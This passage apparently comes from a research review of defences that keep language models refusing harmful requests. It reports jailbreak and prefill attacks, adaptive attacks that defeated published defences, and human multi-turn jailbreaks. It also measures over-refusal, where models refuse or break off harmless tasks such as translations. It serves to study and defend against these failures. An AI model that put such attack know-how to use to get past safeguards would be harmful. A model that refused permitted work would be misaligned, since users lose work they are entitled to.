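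| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench | Undefended | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |

Most of the vulnerability comes from abliteration. The paper counts a request as broken if any of 96 versions of that attack succeeds, which raises the figures. But a single version chosen in advance still broke SEAM on 84% of the AdvBench requests.

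The prefill added only 4 to 9 percentage points, which may be due more to a weak prefill than to resistant models. Bach and colleagues had used openings written for each AdvBench request and found an ASR of 90.1% on the same undefended model, compared with 10% here. The two studies used different judges, but a generic opening is clearly a much weaker test. It doesn't show how TAR and SEAM would respond to the start of a real harmful answer.

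Kuo and colleagues also propose abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART, which simulates abliteration during training and makes harmful answers less likely afterwards. On Gemma-3-1B, it lowered the prefill ASR from 20% to 5%. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it lowered the abliteration ASR by 34 points but left the ASR after fine-tuning at about 77%. TAR lowered the ASR after fine-tuning to about 50%, and TAR with ART lowered it to 43%. Combining defences for different attacks therefore helped, but the model still failed often.

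### What each method has achieved

The figures below come from different models, attacks and judges, so only the before-and-after figures within a cell are comparable. Percentages are ASRs unless the cell gives another measure, and a dash marks a missing result.

| Method | Against prefilled text | Against harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples | 42.1% to 2.8% with five tokens | 88.9% to 55.2% |
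| Reset token | 85.0% to 2.6% with a short promise to help | 42.9% on one kind of prompt, compared with 41.4% for ordinary safety training |
| Representation rerouting | 84.9% to 3.3% | 72.5% to 84.8% |
| Triplet loss | — | Average harmfulness score 0.85 with and without it |
| Latent adversarial training | 48.8% to 6.8%, combined with embedding attacks | Worst harmfulness score above 0.74 |
| RECAP | Unsafe answers after injected reasoning: 54.9% to 1.3% | — |
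| Constrained loss | — | 88.9% to 4.6%, if the provider runs the training |
| RepNoise | — | Large gain at first, none in the worst repeated runs |
| TAR | 20% to 9% with a generic opening | 72.5% to 63.9% in its developers' test, about 77% to 50% in a later one |
| SEAM | 20% to 6% with a generic opening | A smaller reduction than TAR's in the same test |
| ART | 20% to 5% with a generic opening | No change |

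When a developer releases the weights, some of these methods make accidental damage less likely, but none has reliably stopped a determined attacker from removing the refusals.

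## How do the reported gains hold up under independent and adaptive tests?

Many of the reported gains shrink when other researchers test them, or when attackers adapt to the defence. The gains reported for circuit breakers have shrunk the most. Two groups bypassed them on every request they tested, and human testers did so on about half. Training on recovery examples still protects a model against short prefills, but after 500 harmful tokens a model trained this way refused only about half the time. The re-tests differed in what they allowed attackers to do, and some have flaws.

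### Why old attacks make a weak test

Developers usually test a defence on existing attacks, such as a fixed list of prompts that worked on earlier models or a general attack program like GCG with its default settings. Real attackers can study the defence and keep changing their approach until something works. An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence.

The two tests can give very different results. Suppose, for example, that a defence blocks all 1,000 prompts on a published list, but one in 50 new prompts gets through. The attack success rate (ASR) on the list is 0%, but an attacker who writes 200 new prompts has a 98% chance that at least one works, if each succeeds independently. An attacker who learns from each failure would need fewer prompts to have the same chance.

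*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they expected to work best. The original papers reported attack success rates (ASRs) near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks raised the ASR above 90% for most of them. One defence, which trains a model to ignore malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, had an ASR of 2% on a fixed set of attacks and 96% under an adaptive attack.

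The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, because an attack optimised for a high score can fool the judge instead of breaking the defence.

The researchers set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence at all. Their results therefore don't show how much effort an ordinary user would need to break one. They accept that detectors, one of the kinds of defence they broke, can still stop unskilled attackers.

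A single adaptive attack is also not enough to show that a defense is robust. Zhang, Chi and colleagues tested their reset token with an attack adapted to it, but AutoDAN, which was not designed for resets, succeeded more often.

### Circuit breakers, tested again

Zou and colleagues had reported that attacks on the input embeddings rarely worked against circuit breakers. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, doubted this. In other areas of machine learning, an attacker who can adjust the input without limit should always succeed, so a low rate suggests a badly tuned attack. They reran the test on the published models, using the original evaluation script and the HarmBench judge:

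| Embedding attack on circuit breakers | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Better attack settings | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Better settings, any of 20 answers harmful | 100% | 100% |

Better settings alone raised the attack success rate nearly fourfold on Mistral and more than fivefold on Llama-3, even though the researchers had not tuned those settings to either model.

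The last row also changes the scoring by counting the worst of 20 answers. This makes sense because an attacker can read them all and keep the most useful one, but it also gives the judge 20 chances to make a mistake. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 random answers and found one that the judge had wrongly labeled harmful, though other answers to the same request were harmful anyway. Among 20 answers that the judge had labeled harmless, they found three harmful ones. They concluded that the judge probably did not exaggerate the ASR.

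Simko and colleagues later found that this judge tends to label incoherent answers as harmful. The attack clearly gets past the defence, but their finding adds to the doubt about how often the attacker gets a usable answer.

Schwinn and Geisler add two caveats. The same attack succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers, so the weakness is not specific to circuit breakers. An attacker needs direct access to the model to adjust embeddings, so the threat is mostly to open-weight models, and anyone with the weights can also fine-tune away the refusals. The re-test is therefore stronger evidence against the original measurement than of a new danger.

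Nasr and colleagues attacked circuit breakers through the prompt, without access to embeddings. They used a second model that learned to write more effective prompts, and reached an ASR of 100% on HarmBench requests. They attribute this result to training on a fixed set of known attacks, which fails to prepare a model for new ones. That explanation fits circuit breakers poorly, because Zou and colleagues trained on harmful answers and not on any of the attacks they tested. A better explanation may be that the training data left gaps in the harmful content it covered, since Zou and colleagues had found that this coverage matters.

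### Human testers in longer conversations

Most automated attacks send a single message, while people can build up to a request over several. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced testers to try this on four defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Three used methods already described: representation rerouting, latent adversarial training, and DeRTa, which trains a model to switch to a refusal at any point in a harmful answer. The fourth was CYGNET, a closed model that also uses circuit breaking.

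The testers had an ordinary chat window and could not write any part of the model's answer. Each had up to 30 minutes per request, and as many as three could try the same one. A success counted only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both agreed that the answer was harmful. The table gives ASRs on 240 HarmBench requests:

| Defence | Best single automated attack | Any of six automated attacks | Human testers |
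|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.4% |

The automated results for CYGNET come from its developers, who may have used a different system prompt. Even so, someone choosing between CYGNET and plain rerouting based on the automated results would have picked the model that people broke more often.

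More than 90% of the successful conversations took more than one turn. Successful attempts took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence. The testers were professionals, though, and most had already tested several leading models before release.

Li and colleagues warn against comparing the human and automated columns directly. The automated attacks ran with default settings and a single turn, and some used the model's weights, which the human testers could not use. A larger problem is that the table has no undefended model, so readers can't tell how often the same testers would have broken ordinary Llama-3, or how much protection each defence added. One tester found the model with latent adversarial training only marginally harder to break than normal Llama-3, while another called it stronger than most models they had worked with.

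DeRTa's poor result is the most relevant to late refusals. Its developers had reported an average attack success rate of 2.2% over six attacks on LLaMA3-70B-Instruct. In this test, the six automated attacks on the 8-billion-parameter model had success rates between 16% and 35%. The requests, the judges and most of the attacks also differed, so model size may not explain the whole gap.

Longer conversations may also weaken late refusals in a way a prefill test would miss. Each turn starts a new answer, and an attacker can spread the harm over several answers that look harmless individually. One tester reported that the DeRTa model could often be persuaded to help again after refusing. With the rerouted model, a single nonsense reply tended to ruin the rest of the conversation, so the testers had to start over.

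Testers also had the impression that the rerouted model's nonsense depended on particular terms. This is some evidence against one of the main hopes for the method, that it would respond to harmful meaning whatever the wording.

### Prefills far longer than the training examples

None of these re-tests used prefilled answers, the attack that recovery training is meant to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. Qi and colleagues had trained on harmful prefixes of at most 100 tokens and tested prefills of at most 40.

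Well-aligned models rarely write long harmful answers, so the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to comply and gave it requests from four public sets, including AdvBench and HEx-PHI. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens, and the researchers could cut them off at any length. They then had each tested model continue the cut-off answers for 50 tokens and searched the new text for refusal phrases such as "I cannot".

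A 25-token prefill lowered refusals on AdvBench from nearly 100% to below 10%, even in recent models such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. After a 500-token prefill, ordinary Gemma-2-9B refused 0% to 1.3% of requests, depending on the set, while a version trained with recovery examples refused 47.0% to 61.3%.

When prefills were five times as long as the longest prefixes in Qi and colleagues' method, the model still recovered about half the time, so it had learned something more general than refusing within the first 100 tokens. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues understate this result when they conclude that recovery training only moves the point of failure further into the answer and starts an arms race over length. But the defence does weaken as the prefill grows, and attackers can easily improve their chances by choosing a longer one.

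The 50-token limit makes the figures harder to interpret. A model with a constant 1.4% chance of turning to a refusal at each token would do so within 50 tokens in about half its answers, and within 200 tokens in about 94%. Another model might refuse half the requests immediately and never refuse the others. Both would score about 50%, although the first would eventually stop nearly every long answer. The keyword search also counts nonsense or a harmless change of subject as a failure, and it counts a refusal phrase as a success even if the model later resumes the harmful answer.

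Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, refused less than 25% of the time when its response was prefilled with 100 harmful tokens. With longer prefills, its refusal rate fell to between 0% and 15%. These results show that a leading commercial model could be drawn into long harmful answers. The paper calls the model deeply aligned but does not explain how Anthropic trained it, so the results are not evidence of how well recovery examples work at that scale.

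### Starting the model's turn again

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues used the long prefills to test their own defence, Any-Depth Alignment (ADA), which works while the model is writing and leaves its weights unchanged.

In a chat model, a few special tokens, which the researchers call the assistant header, mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. In ordinary safety training, refusals come directly after this header, so the model is most likely to refuse there. ADA uses this shallow alignment, without correcting it, by inserting the header again partway through an answer so that the next token is at the start of a turn.

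The first version repeats these steps at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens:

1. Copy the model's current state and add the header to the copy.
2. Let the model write up to 20 tokens from there.
3. If those tokens contain a refusal, stop the answer and show the refusal. Otherwise, discard the copy and continue the original answer.

The second version doesn't write any test tokens. It reads the hidden state h at one token of the inserted header and estimates the probability that the answer is harmful:

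p = σ(w · h + b)

As before, σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights w and the constant b using about 600,000 labelled states, taken every 25 tokens from harmful and harmless answers. The resulting linear probe was more than 99.5% accurate on separate validation data across the models tested.

A probe on the last token of the answer did worse. At the start of an answer, the states for harmful and harmless cases overlapped. As the answer went on, they became easier to separate at the inserted header and harder to separate at the latest ordinary token. This fits the earlier evidence that a model can still recognise harm after it has stopped refusing, and suggests that the header makes that recognition easier to detect.

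The table gives the share of requests that each method refused or blocked on Gemma-2-9B after 500 harmful tokens:

| Method | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Recovery examples | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Header inserted again | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Probe on the header | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
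| Model asked whether its answer is harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 98.7% |
| Separate classifier (IBM Granite Guardian) | 99.6% | 98.0% | 95.6% | 98.7% |

The probe stayed near 100% for prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. The researchers could try only the first version on Claude, because outsiders cannot read its hidden states. That version raised refusals to at least 90% at every prefill length.

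Simpler checks did almost as well on this model, as the last two rows show. The probe's main advantage is speed. It took about 25 milliseconds at any length, while a separate classifier took nearly 500 milliseconds on a 10,000-token answer. Asking the model to judge itself worked poorly on reasoning models.

The comparison is unfair to recovery training in one respect, because a recovery-trained model has to write a recognisable refusal within 50 tokens, while the probe and the classifier only have to label existing text.

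The probe's training data may also be a problem. According to the paper's main text, the harmful and harmless examples came from two public collections, but the appendix lists the source of the harmful ones as the jailbroken GPT model, which also wrote the test prefills. If the appendix is right, the probe could have learned to recognise that model's style as well as harm.

The tests with attack prompts help with this doubt, because there the tested model wrote the harmful text itself. The table gives average ASRs over GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP on 50 AdvBench requests:

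| Model | No added defence | Recovery examples | Header inserted again | Probe on the header |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.0% | 12.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5% | 62.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0% | — | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0% | — | 31.5% | 5.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 98.0% | — | 60.0% | 2.0% |

The probe evidently detects more than one model's style. Inserting the header works less well on models with weak safety training because it can only bring out refusals the model already tends to make.

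However, nobody designed these attacks to get past ADA. Nasr and colleagues attacked four detectors that look for malicious instructions in text, and their attacks could use each detector's score as feedback. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth. A probe on hidden states may be easier or harder to fool than these detectors, but a low ASR against older attacks doesn't show which.

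ADA also weakened after harmless fine-tuning. The paper emphasises that the probe still stopped more than 99% of 100-token prefills on Gemma-2-9B after 1,000 training steps. But AutoDAN's success rate rose from 2% before fine-tuning to between 38% and 50% after 500 steps, depending on how the researchers ran the probe.

Recovery training fared much worse. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on harmless data cut recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate after a 100-token prefill from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had found that recovery-trained Llama-2 kept most of its safety after harmless fine-tuning, but they tested it without a prefill. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore preserve a model's opening refusal but remove its ability to recover later in a response.

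The paper also reports that on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the probe wrongly flagged 0.4%, while Gemma alone refused 14.0%. The 0.4% counts only the probe's flags. Users would still receive the model's own refusals, so adding ADA cannot reduce the total to 0.4%.

ADA works only if the operator controls the software that runs the model, because anyone with the weights can run it without the checks. Some harmful text may also reach the user before a check stops the answer.

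### What Anthropic reports about its own models

In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a public report on the model, Anthropic says the model does better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, including resistance to misuse, but has "a few minor regressions" in susceptibility to prefills and harmful system prompts. A newer model can therefore be safer overall but slightly easier to influence with a prefill. The summary gives no ASR, so the result cannot be compared with the published attacks.

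A company can also add protection outside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes classifiers that detect cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. After internal and external testing, Anthropic judged these safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. Because the classifiers are separate from the model, a prefill test on the model alone would not measure the safety of the whole service. Testing the service would also not show how deep the model's own alignment goes.

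### Which results have held up

The best-supported claim is that recovery examples protect against short prefills. Bach and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, also found that recovery training worked well on Llama-2. The gain against attack prompts depends much more on the model. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* also found recovery training much less effective on Gemma-2-9B than on its other models, so the result in *Any-Depth Alignment* is less likely to be due to chance.

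Re-tests contradict the claim that circuit breakers broadly resist unseen attacks, but they neither confirm nor refute the reported attack success rate of 3.3% against a short prefill on Llama-3.

The evidence on learned backtracking is also incomplete. Other groups found weak results for the reset token in reasoning models and after fine-tuning, but both settings differ from the original prefill test. RECAP's advantage over plain reinforcement learning shrank when a rival group tested it, and disappeared on one model. The only figures for ADA still come from its developers, who chose the prefills, trained the probe and decided what counted as a refusal.

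## What do these methods cost in helpfulness?

Most of the measured losses in helpfulness are small. In their developers' tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters, recovery training, backtracking, representation rerouting and RECAP lowered scores for general ability by less than 5%, and sometimes raised them. The effect on refusals of harmless requests varies more, depending on the model and the training data. This kind of training also seems especially likely to make models stop partway through a harmless answer because some of its text looks dangerous, but researchers know less about this problem.

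### Four costs and how researchers measure them

| Cost | Usual measurement |
|---|---|
| Lower general ability | Scores on ordinary questions, mathematics and coding |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Refusal rate on harmless prompts that sound dangerous |
| Harmless answers broken off midway | Seldom measured directly |
| Slower or wasted generation | Wait for the first useful token, and useful tokens per second |

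A good result on one of these measurements is weak evidence of good results on the others. For example, a model could solve every math problem and still refuse to explain how to kill a Python process.

### General ability

AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. MT-Bench scores answers to multi-turn questions, including writing and mathematics, out of 10. Open LLM is an average over several standard tests, and MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems. The table compares backtracking with a model trained on the same data without resets, RECAP with a model trained with plain reinforcement learning, and the other methods with the original model.

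| Method and model | Test | Comparison model | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat | AlpacaEval | 51.8% | 49.5% |
| Backtracking, Llama-3-8B | MT-Bench | 6.68 | 7.12 |
| Backtracking, Gemma-2-2B | MT-Bench | 5.20 | 4.96 |
| Rerouting, Llama-3-8B | MT-Bench | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Rerouting, Llama-3-8B | Open LLM | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| Rerouting, Mistral-7B | MT-Bench | 7.60 | 7.53 |
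| Rerouting, Mistral-7B | Open LLM | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| RECAP, R1-distilled Llama-8B | MATH-500 | 82.2% | 83.6% |
| RECAP, R1-distilled Qwen-14B | MATH-500 | 88.8% | 90.0% |

Qi and colleagues ran AlpacaEval with Llama-2's official safety system prompt, which tends to lower win rates, so their figures can't be compared with public rankings. The 2.3-point drop is small, probably because most of the training weight was on harmless requests answered in the model's original words.

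Zhang, Chi and colleagues conclude that backtracking does not reduce helpfulness, although Gemma's MT-Bench score fell both after supervised training alone and after DPO. Llama's score rose in both cases, but there is no obvious reason why learning to reset would improve answers to ordinary questions, where the models almost never reset. Llama's gain of 0.44 therefore suggests that MT-Bench scores can vary that much between training runs for unrelated reasons, in which case backtracking may not have caused Gemma's loss of 0.24 either.

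These tests can detect serious damage. Zou and colleagues also tested the Mistral model that other researchers had trained against GCG attacks. It scored 6.00 on MT-Bench and 61.2 on Open LLM, well below both the ordinary Mistral model and the rerouted one, though part of that gap may come from other differences in training. Too strong a constraint can also do serious damage. Llama-2 lost nearly all its mathematical ability when it was fine-tuned with a uniformly tight loss.

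RECAP shows no loss in mathematics compared with plain reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the 8B model scored 70.0% before training, 66.7% after plain reinforcement learning and 70.0% after RECAP, but the 3.3-point difference is a single problem.

### How much of the training data should be about safety

Zhang, Chi and colleagues first tried an even mix of safety data and general data, which substantially reduced helpfulness without meaningfully improving safety. They then aimed for 90% general data, ending up with 12,260 general pairs and 1,367 safety pairs, and this mix produced the results above. They give no figures for the even mix, so it is not clear at what share of safety data, between 10% and 50%, helpfulness starts to fall.

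Recovery training and DeRTa also use mostly ordinary data, but the content of that data matters as well as its share. Thousands of ordinary questions can preserve a model's general ability without teaching it anything about harmless requests that sound dangerous. For example, DeRTa's over-refusal fell only when its developers added borderline examples.

### Refusing harmless requests

The usual test for over-refusal is XSTest. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes its 250 handwritten safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The unsafe prompts are meant to catch models that do well on the safe ones by answering everything. The paper also mentions a concern that XSTest is becoming too easy for the best models.

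Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that the original Gemma-2-9B model refused 14.0% of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts and the recovery-trained version refused 12.8%, a difference of about three prompts. The recovery-trained model refused no more than 2.0% of questions on any of seven standard tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge.

They nevertheless write that recovery training substantially increases over-refusal, often to double-digit rates. Gemma's rate is in double digits, but it was higher before the training. They also report more over-refusal on Llama-2, where recovery training reduced attacks much more than it did on Gemma. So the effect on over-refusal may depend on the model, and over-refusal may rise more where the training improves safety more.

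XSTest is not a fair test of circuit breakers because Zou and colleagues included its prompts in the retain set used for training. A low refusal rate on those prompts would not show how the model treats other harmless requests that sound dangerous. A fair test would need new prompts and would have to count nonsensical responses as well as refusals.

The choice of test can also reverse the ranking of two defences. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Two defences refused less than 1% of questions on standard tests, but on XSTest they refused 8 and 16 percentage points more than the undefended model. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found the opposite pattern with the external classifier Llama Guard 4, which flagged 1.3% of cases on XSTest but 13.2% on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and 6.7% on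 the programming problems in HumanEval. Tuning a defence to do well on XSTest could therefore leave it unreliable on ordinary work.

*Beyond the Prompt* also compares a classifier that examines the prompt with one that examines the response. The prompt classifier refused no more XSTest prompts than the undefended model did, while the response classifier refused more. The paper suggests that examining the response catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. Recovery training and backtracking may involve a similar trade-off, because they also make refusal depend on the response, though through training instead of a classifier.

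### Drawing the boundary more finely

Some harmless requests are hard for a model to tell from harmful ones because it represents the two similarly. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) examined the hidden states of Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on OR-Bench, a larger set of harmless prompts. In these hidden states, the 80,000 general prompts, which models rarely refuse, were close to clearly harmless requests, while the 1,000 hardest were closer to harmful ones. The paper uses this finding to select new test prompts near the boundary, where harmless examples give the most information about which requests the model refuses.

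*DDOR* (2026) adapts delta debugging, a software-testing technique that narrows a failing input down to the part that causes the failure. Its repairs reduced over-refusal by an average of 52% on OR-Bench and 86% on XSTest, though the XSTest result was only slightly better than rewriting the whole prompt. It also used OR-Bench prompts to generate test cases that models refused 19% more often than the originals.

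RECAP tries to correct over-refusal during training, with prefills that argue for refusing harmless requests. Peng and colleagues measured helpfulness on XSTest and on the harmless prompts in Fortress, with higher scores being better:

| Model and test | Original | Plain reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama-8B, XSTest | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |
| R1-distilled Llama-8B, Fortress | 90.0 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
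| R1-distilled Qwen-14B, XSTest | 96.0 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-14B, Fortress | 95.0 | 95.0 | 97.6 |

Plain reinforcement learning made the 8B model clearly less helpful, and RECAP avoided this. The 14B model lost no helpfulness under plain reinforcement learning, so RECAP had little to recover. Peng and colleagues report that RECAP gained an average of 7.8% over plain reinforcement learning, but this figure averages relative changes, and nearly all of it comes from the 8B model. The benefit was even larger for a third model, Qwen3-4B, which scored 72.1 on XSTest with plain reinforcement learning and 91.0 with RECAP.

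The over-cautious prefills plausibly caused these gains, because reasoning models tend to match the caution or helpfulness of the reasoning they are given. Qwen3-4B's XSTest score rose from 84.0 to 93.2 without any training when Peng and colleagues started its thinking with more helpful reasoning from another model. Practice at rejecting needless caution could weaken that tendency.

However, their experiments that varied the share of prefilled requests and the length of prefills used prefills only on harmful requests. Helpfulness fell as the share grew, and also when prefills reached 700 words. This suggests that practice at overruling harmful reasoning can push a model towards refusing too much, and that the over-cautious prefills may offset this effect. Running RECAP with and without the over-cautious prefills would test this directly.

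### Slower answers and discarded text

Recovery examples and representation rerouting change a model's weights and add no steps when it writes. The 14B model used about as many tokens in total after RECAP as after plain reinforcement learning, although RECAP encourages the model to reconsider, which could have made answers slower. With RECAP, its thinking was slightly longer on safety and over-refusal prompts and shorter on mathematics.

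Backtracking slows responses because the model spends time writing text that the user never receives. Zhang, Chi and colleagues measured this slowdown for Llama-3-8B on a single H100 graphics processor. On the harmful prompts from their safety tests, the first useful token arrived about one second later on average, and useful tokens per second fell by about 12%.

A provider can reduce the slowdown by lowering the reset token's score before the model chooses each token. Lowering it by 5 recovered most of the lost speed, with a similar level of safety. This divides the odds of a reset by e⁵, or about 148, which mainly removes resets that were not almost certain. A reset probability of 50% falls to 0.7%, while one of 99.9% falls only to 87%.

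On ordinary prompts from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, backtracking had almost no effect on throughput and only a small effect on waiting time. A service that streams its answers would also need a buffer, which would add a delay that these measurements do not include.

### When a harmless answer contains alarming text

A good answer can contain text that would be harmful elsewhere. Suppose a user asks for a translation of a letter to give to the police. The writer first complains about a debt, then threatens to burn down the user's house. When the model reaches the threat, its translation so far looks much like an answer to a request for a threatening letter. A model that considers only its answer, and not the user's request, will stop there and leave out the sentence the police need most.

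The same could happen when a manager quotes a threatening email in a complaint, or when a novelist asks for a villain's speech. A security report may describe a weakness in a login page, show how an attacker would exploit it and then explain how to fix it. If a model trained on recovery examples stops after the second part, the reader gets the exploit without the fix. A backtracking model would delete the whole report, while a model with circuit breakers might write nonsense for the rest of it.

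Let a be the alarming text written so far, and compare two probabilities:

P(stop | harmful request, a) and P(stop | harmless request, a)

A deeply aligned model should usually stop if it has begun answering a harmful request, but a helpful model should rarely stop partway through a legitimate answer that happens to look dangerous. Recovery examples teach the model to stop. The harmless examples are meant to preserve ordinary behaviour, but general instruction data probably contain few answers with alarming passages, so they do little to teach the model when to continue. A model could fit all of this training data by learning to stop whenever its own text looks dangerous, whatever the user wanted.

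Representation rerouting may encourage this more strongly. For Llama-3, Zou and colleagues removed the request from some harmful examples, so training disrupted the harmful text without any information about its purpose. Backtracking includes some protection because its preference data penalise resets in the middle of safe answers. But Llama Guard 2 classified those answers as safe, so they probably contain few threats or exploits.

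Some text is dangerous even when the user asks for it as fiction or a translation. Translating a threat doesn't threaten anyone new, but working instructions for a weapon are just as useful inside a story. Attackers also use fiction and translation as disguises, so a model that never stopped in these settings would be easy to exploit. Training examples therefore need to distinguish text that is harmful only in some uses from text that is dangerous in any use.

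### Why harmless prompts are not enough

Most XSTest prompts would not reveal whether a model abandons harmless answers partway through. The question about killing a Python process sounds alarming, but the answer is a few ordinary commands, so a model that starts to answer will probably finish. Standard mathematics and coding tests contain even less to trigger a late refusal. Even when a model does stop partway, a judge that looks for a refusal at the start may count the unfinished answer as helpful.

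Longer answers also give a model more chances to stop wrongly. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly stopping at each token would break off 0.5% of 50-token answers but 18% of 2,000-token answers. In practice, false alarms would cluster around alarming passages, but a test with short answers would still underestimate them. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues report that false refusals by recovery-trained models became less stable at greater depth on harmless tests, though those tests were not designed around answers with alarming passages.

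No established benchmark appears to cover these cases fully. The closest is the dataset in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), which gives Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct legitimate tasks involving harmful or sensitive text, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas or judging the sentiment of a question about killing someone. The paper counts refusals as errors. However, the alarming text is in the prompt, so a model can refuse at the first token. The paper's example texts are also only a sentence long, which leaves little room for an answer to start well and then break off.

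*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) studies requests to rewrite hate speech without the abuse, a task where toxic input is expected. It counts an answer with unnecessary moralising as a partial refusal, which is stricter than counting only outright refusals. This measure could catch an answer that turns into a lecture, but not necessarily one that ends early.

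Such refusals can disrupt real work. *Harmful Suicide Content Detection* (2024) used GPT-4 to translate a Korean dataset into English. The researchers had to check the translations, partly because OpenAI's usage policy might have led the model to refuse to translate some of the content.

Interruptions can also vary between attempts at the same task. In *HWRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can understand unfamiliar hardware designs, a provider's cybersecurity filter stopped 7 of 44 runs on one group of audit tasks, while allowing others with identical task text. The filter was separate from the model's training, but the result shows why one attempt per prompt may not be enough to find late refusals.

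For a more direct test, researchers would insert the same alarming passage into an answer to a harmful request and an answer to a harmless one, then have the model continue each answer several times. They would record how often the model stopped in each case and whether the harmless answer was complete.

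## Should API users be allowed to write part of the model's answer?

Most API users no longer need to write part of a model's answer, known as prefilling, because other features now serve the same purposes. Outside safety testers are the main exception. Anthropic recommended prefilling in 2025 but has rejected it on new models since February 2026. This removes an easy way to get harmful answers from a hosted model, but it does not make the model better at recovering from a harmful beginning. It also takes away outsiders' most direct way of testing that recovery.

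### What a user can change

Software that continues a conversation through Anthropic's API normally resends the whole conversation with each request, including the developer's instructions (the system prompt) and the model's earlier replies, and it can alter any of this text first. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 distinguishes two ways of inserting text in the model's name. In a partial-turn prefill, the model continues an answer that someone else began. In a full-turn prefill, someone adds complete replies that the model never wrote, and the model then starts a new one.

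Anthropic calls the partial-turn version more powerful than the full-turn version. It is probably more powerful because the user writes the first token of the reply, where ordinary safety training has the most effect. After a full-turn prefill, the model still chooses the first token of its next reply.

The model's reasoning is also part of the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record that Claude 4 models, launched in May 2025, returned a summary of their reasoning by default, along with an encrypted copy of the full text, which the developer sends back with the next request. The encryption makes it hard for a developer to insert harmful reasoning, as Peng and colleagues did with open-weight models. But a developer could still leave the encrypted reasoning unchanged and edit the conversation around it.

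### Ordinary uses and their replacements

Anthropic's 2025 guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* described prefilling as a powerful technique. In one example, the user asks for Claude's favourite colour, and the developer starts Claude's answer by saying that if it had to pick, it would be green. The model then has to give reasons for the developer's choice, and a harmful prefill works the same way.

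Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* now lists common uses of prefills and ways to replace them:

| Purpose | Typical prefill | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | An opening brace, to start JSON data | Structured outputs, or a tool that accepts only certain labels |
| No introduction | "Here is the requested summary:" | An instruction to answer directly, with software removing any introduction that remains |
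| Fewer needless refusals | A compliant opening | A clearly worded request |
| Continuing a cut-off answer | The unfinished text | A user message that quotes the end of the text and asks for the rest, or a new attempt |
| Refreshing the context in a long conversation | A reminder in the model's name | The same reminder in the user's message |

The 2025 guide also suggested prefilling a character's name in brackets to keep the model in a role. A developer can now describe the role in the system prompt instead.

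For fixed formats, structured outputs work better than the prefills they replace. The developer supplies a schema of the response's fields and their allowed values, and the API guarantees a response that fits it. Prefilling an opening brace only makes JSON likely. Anthropic released structured outputs in beta in November 2025, about twelve weeks before it launched a model without prefills.

Prefilling is harder to replace when the task is to continue a cut-off answer. A prefilled model resumes at the exact token where the text stopped, while a model asked to continue may repeat or reword text where the two parts meet.

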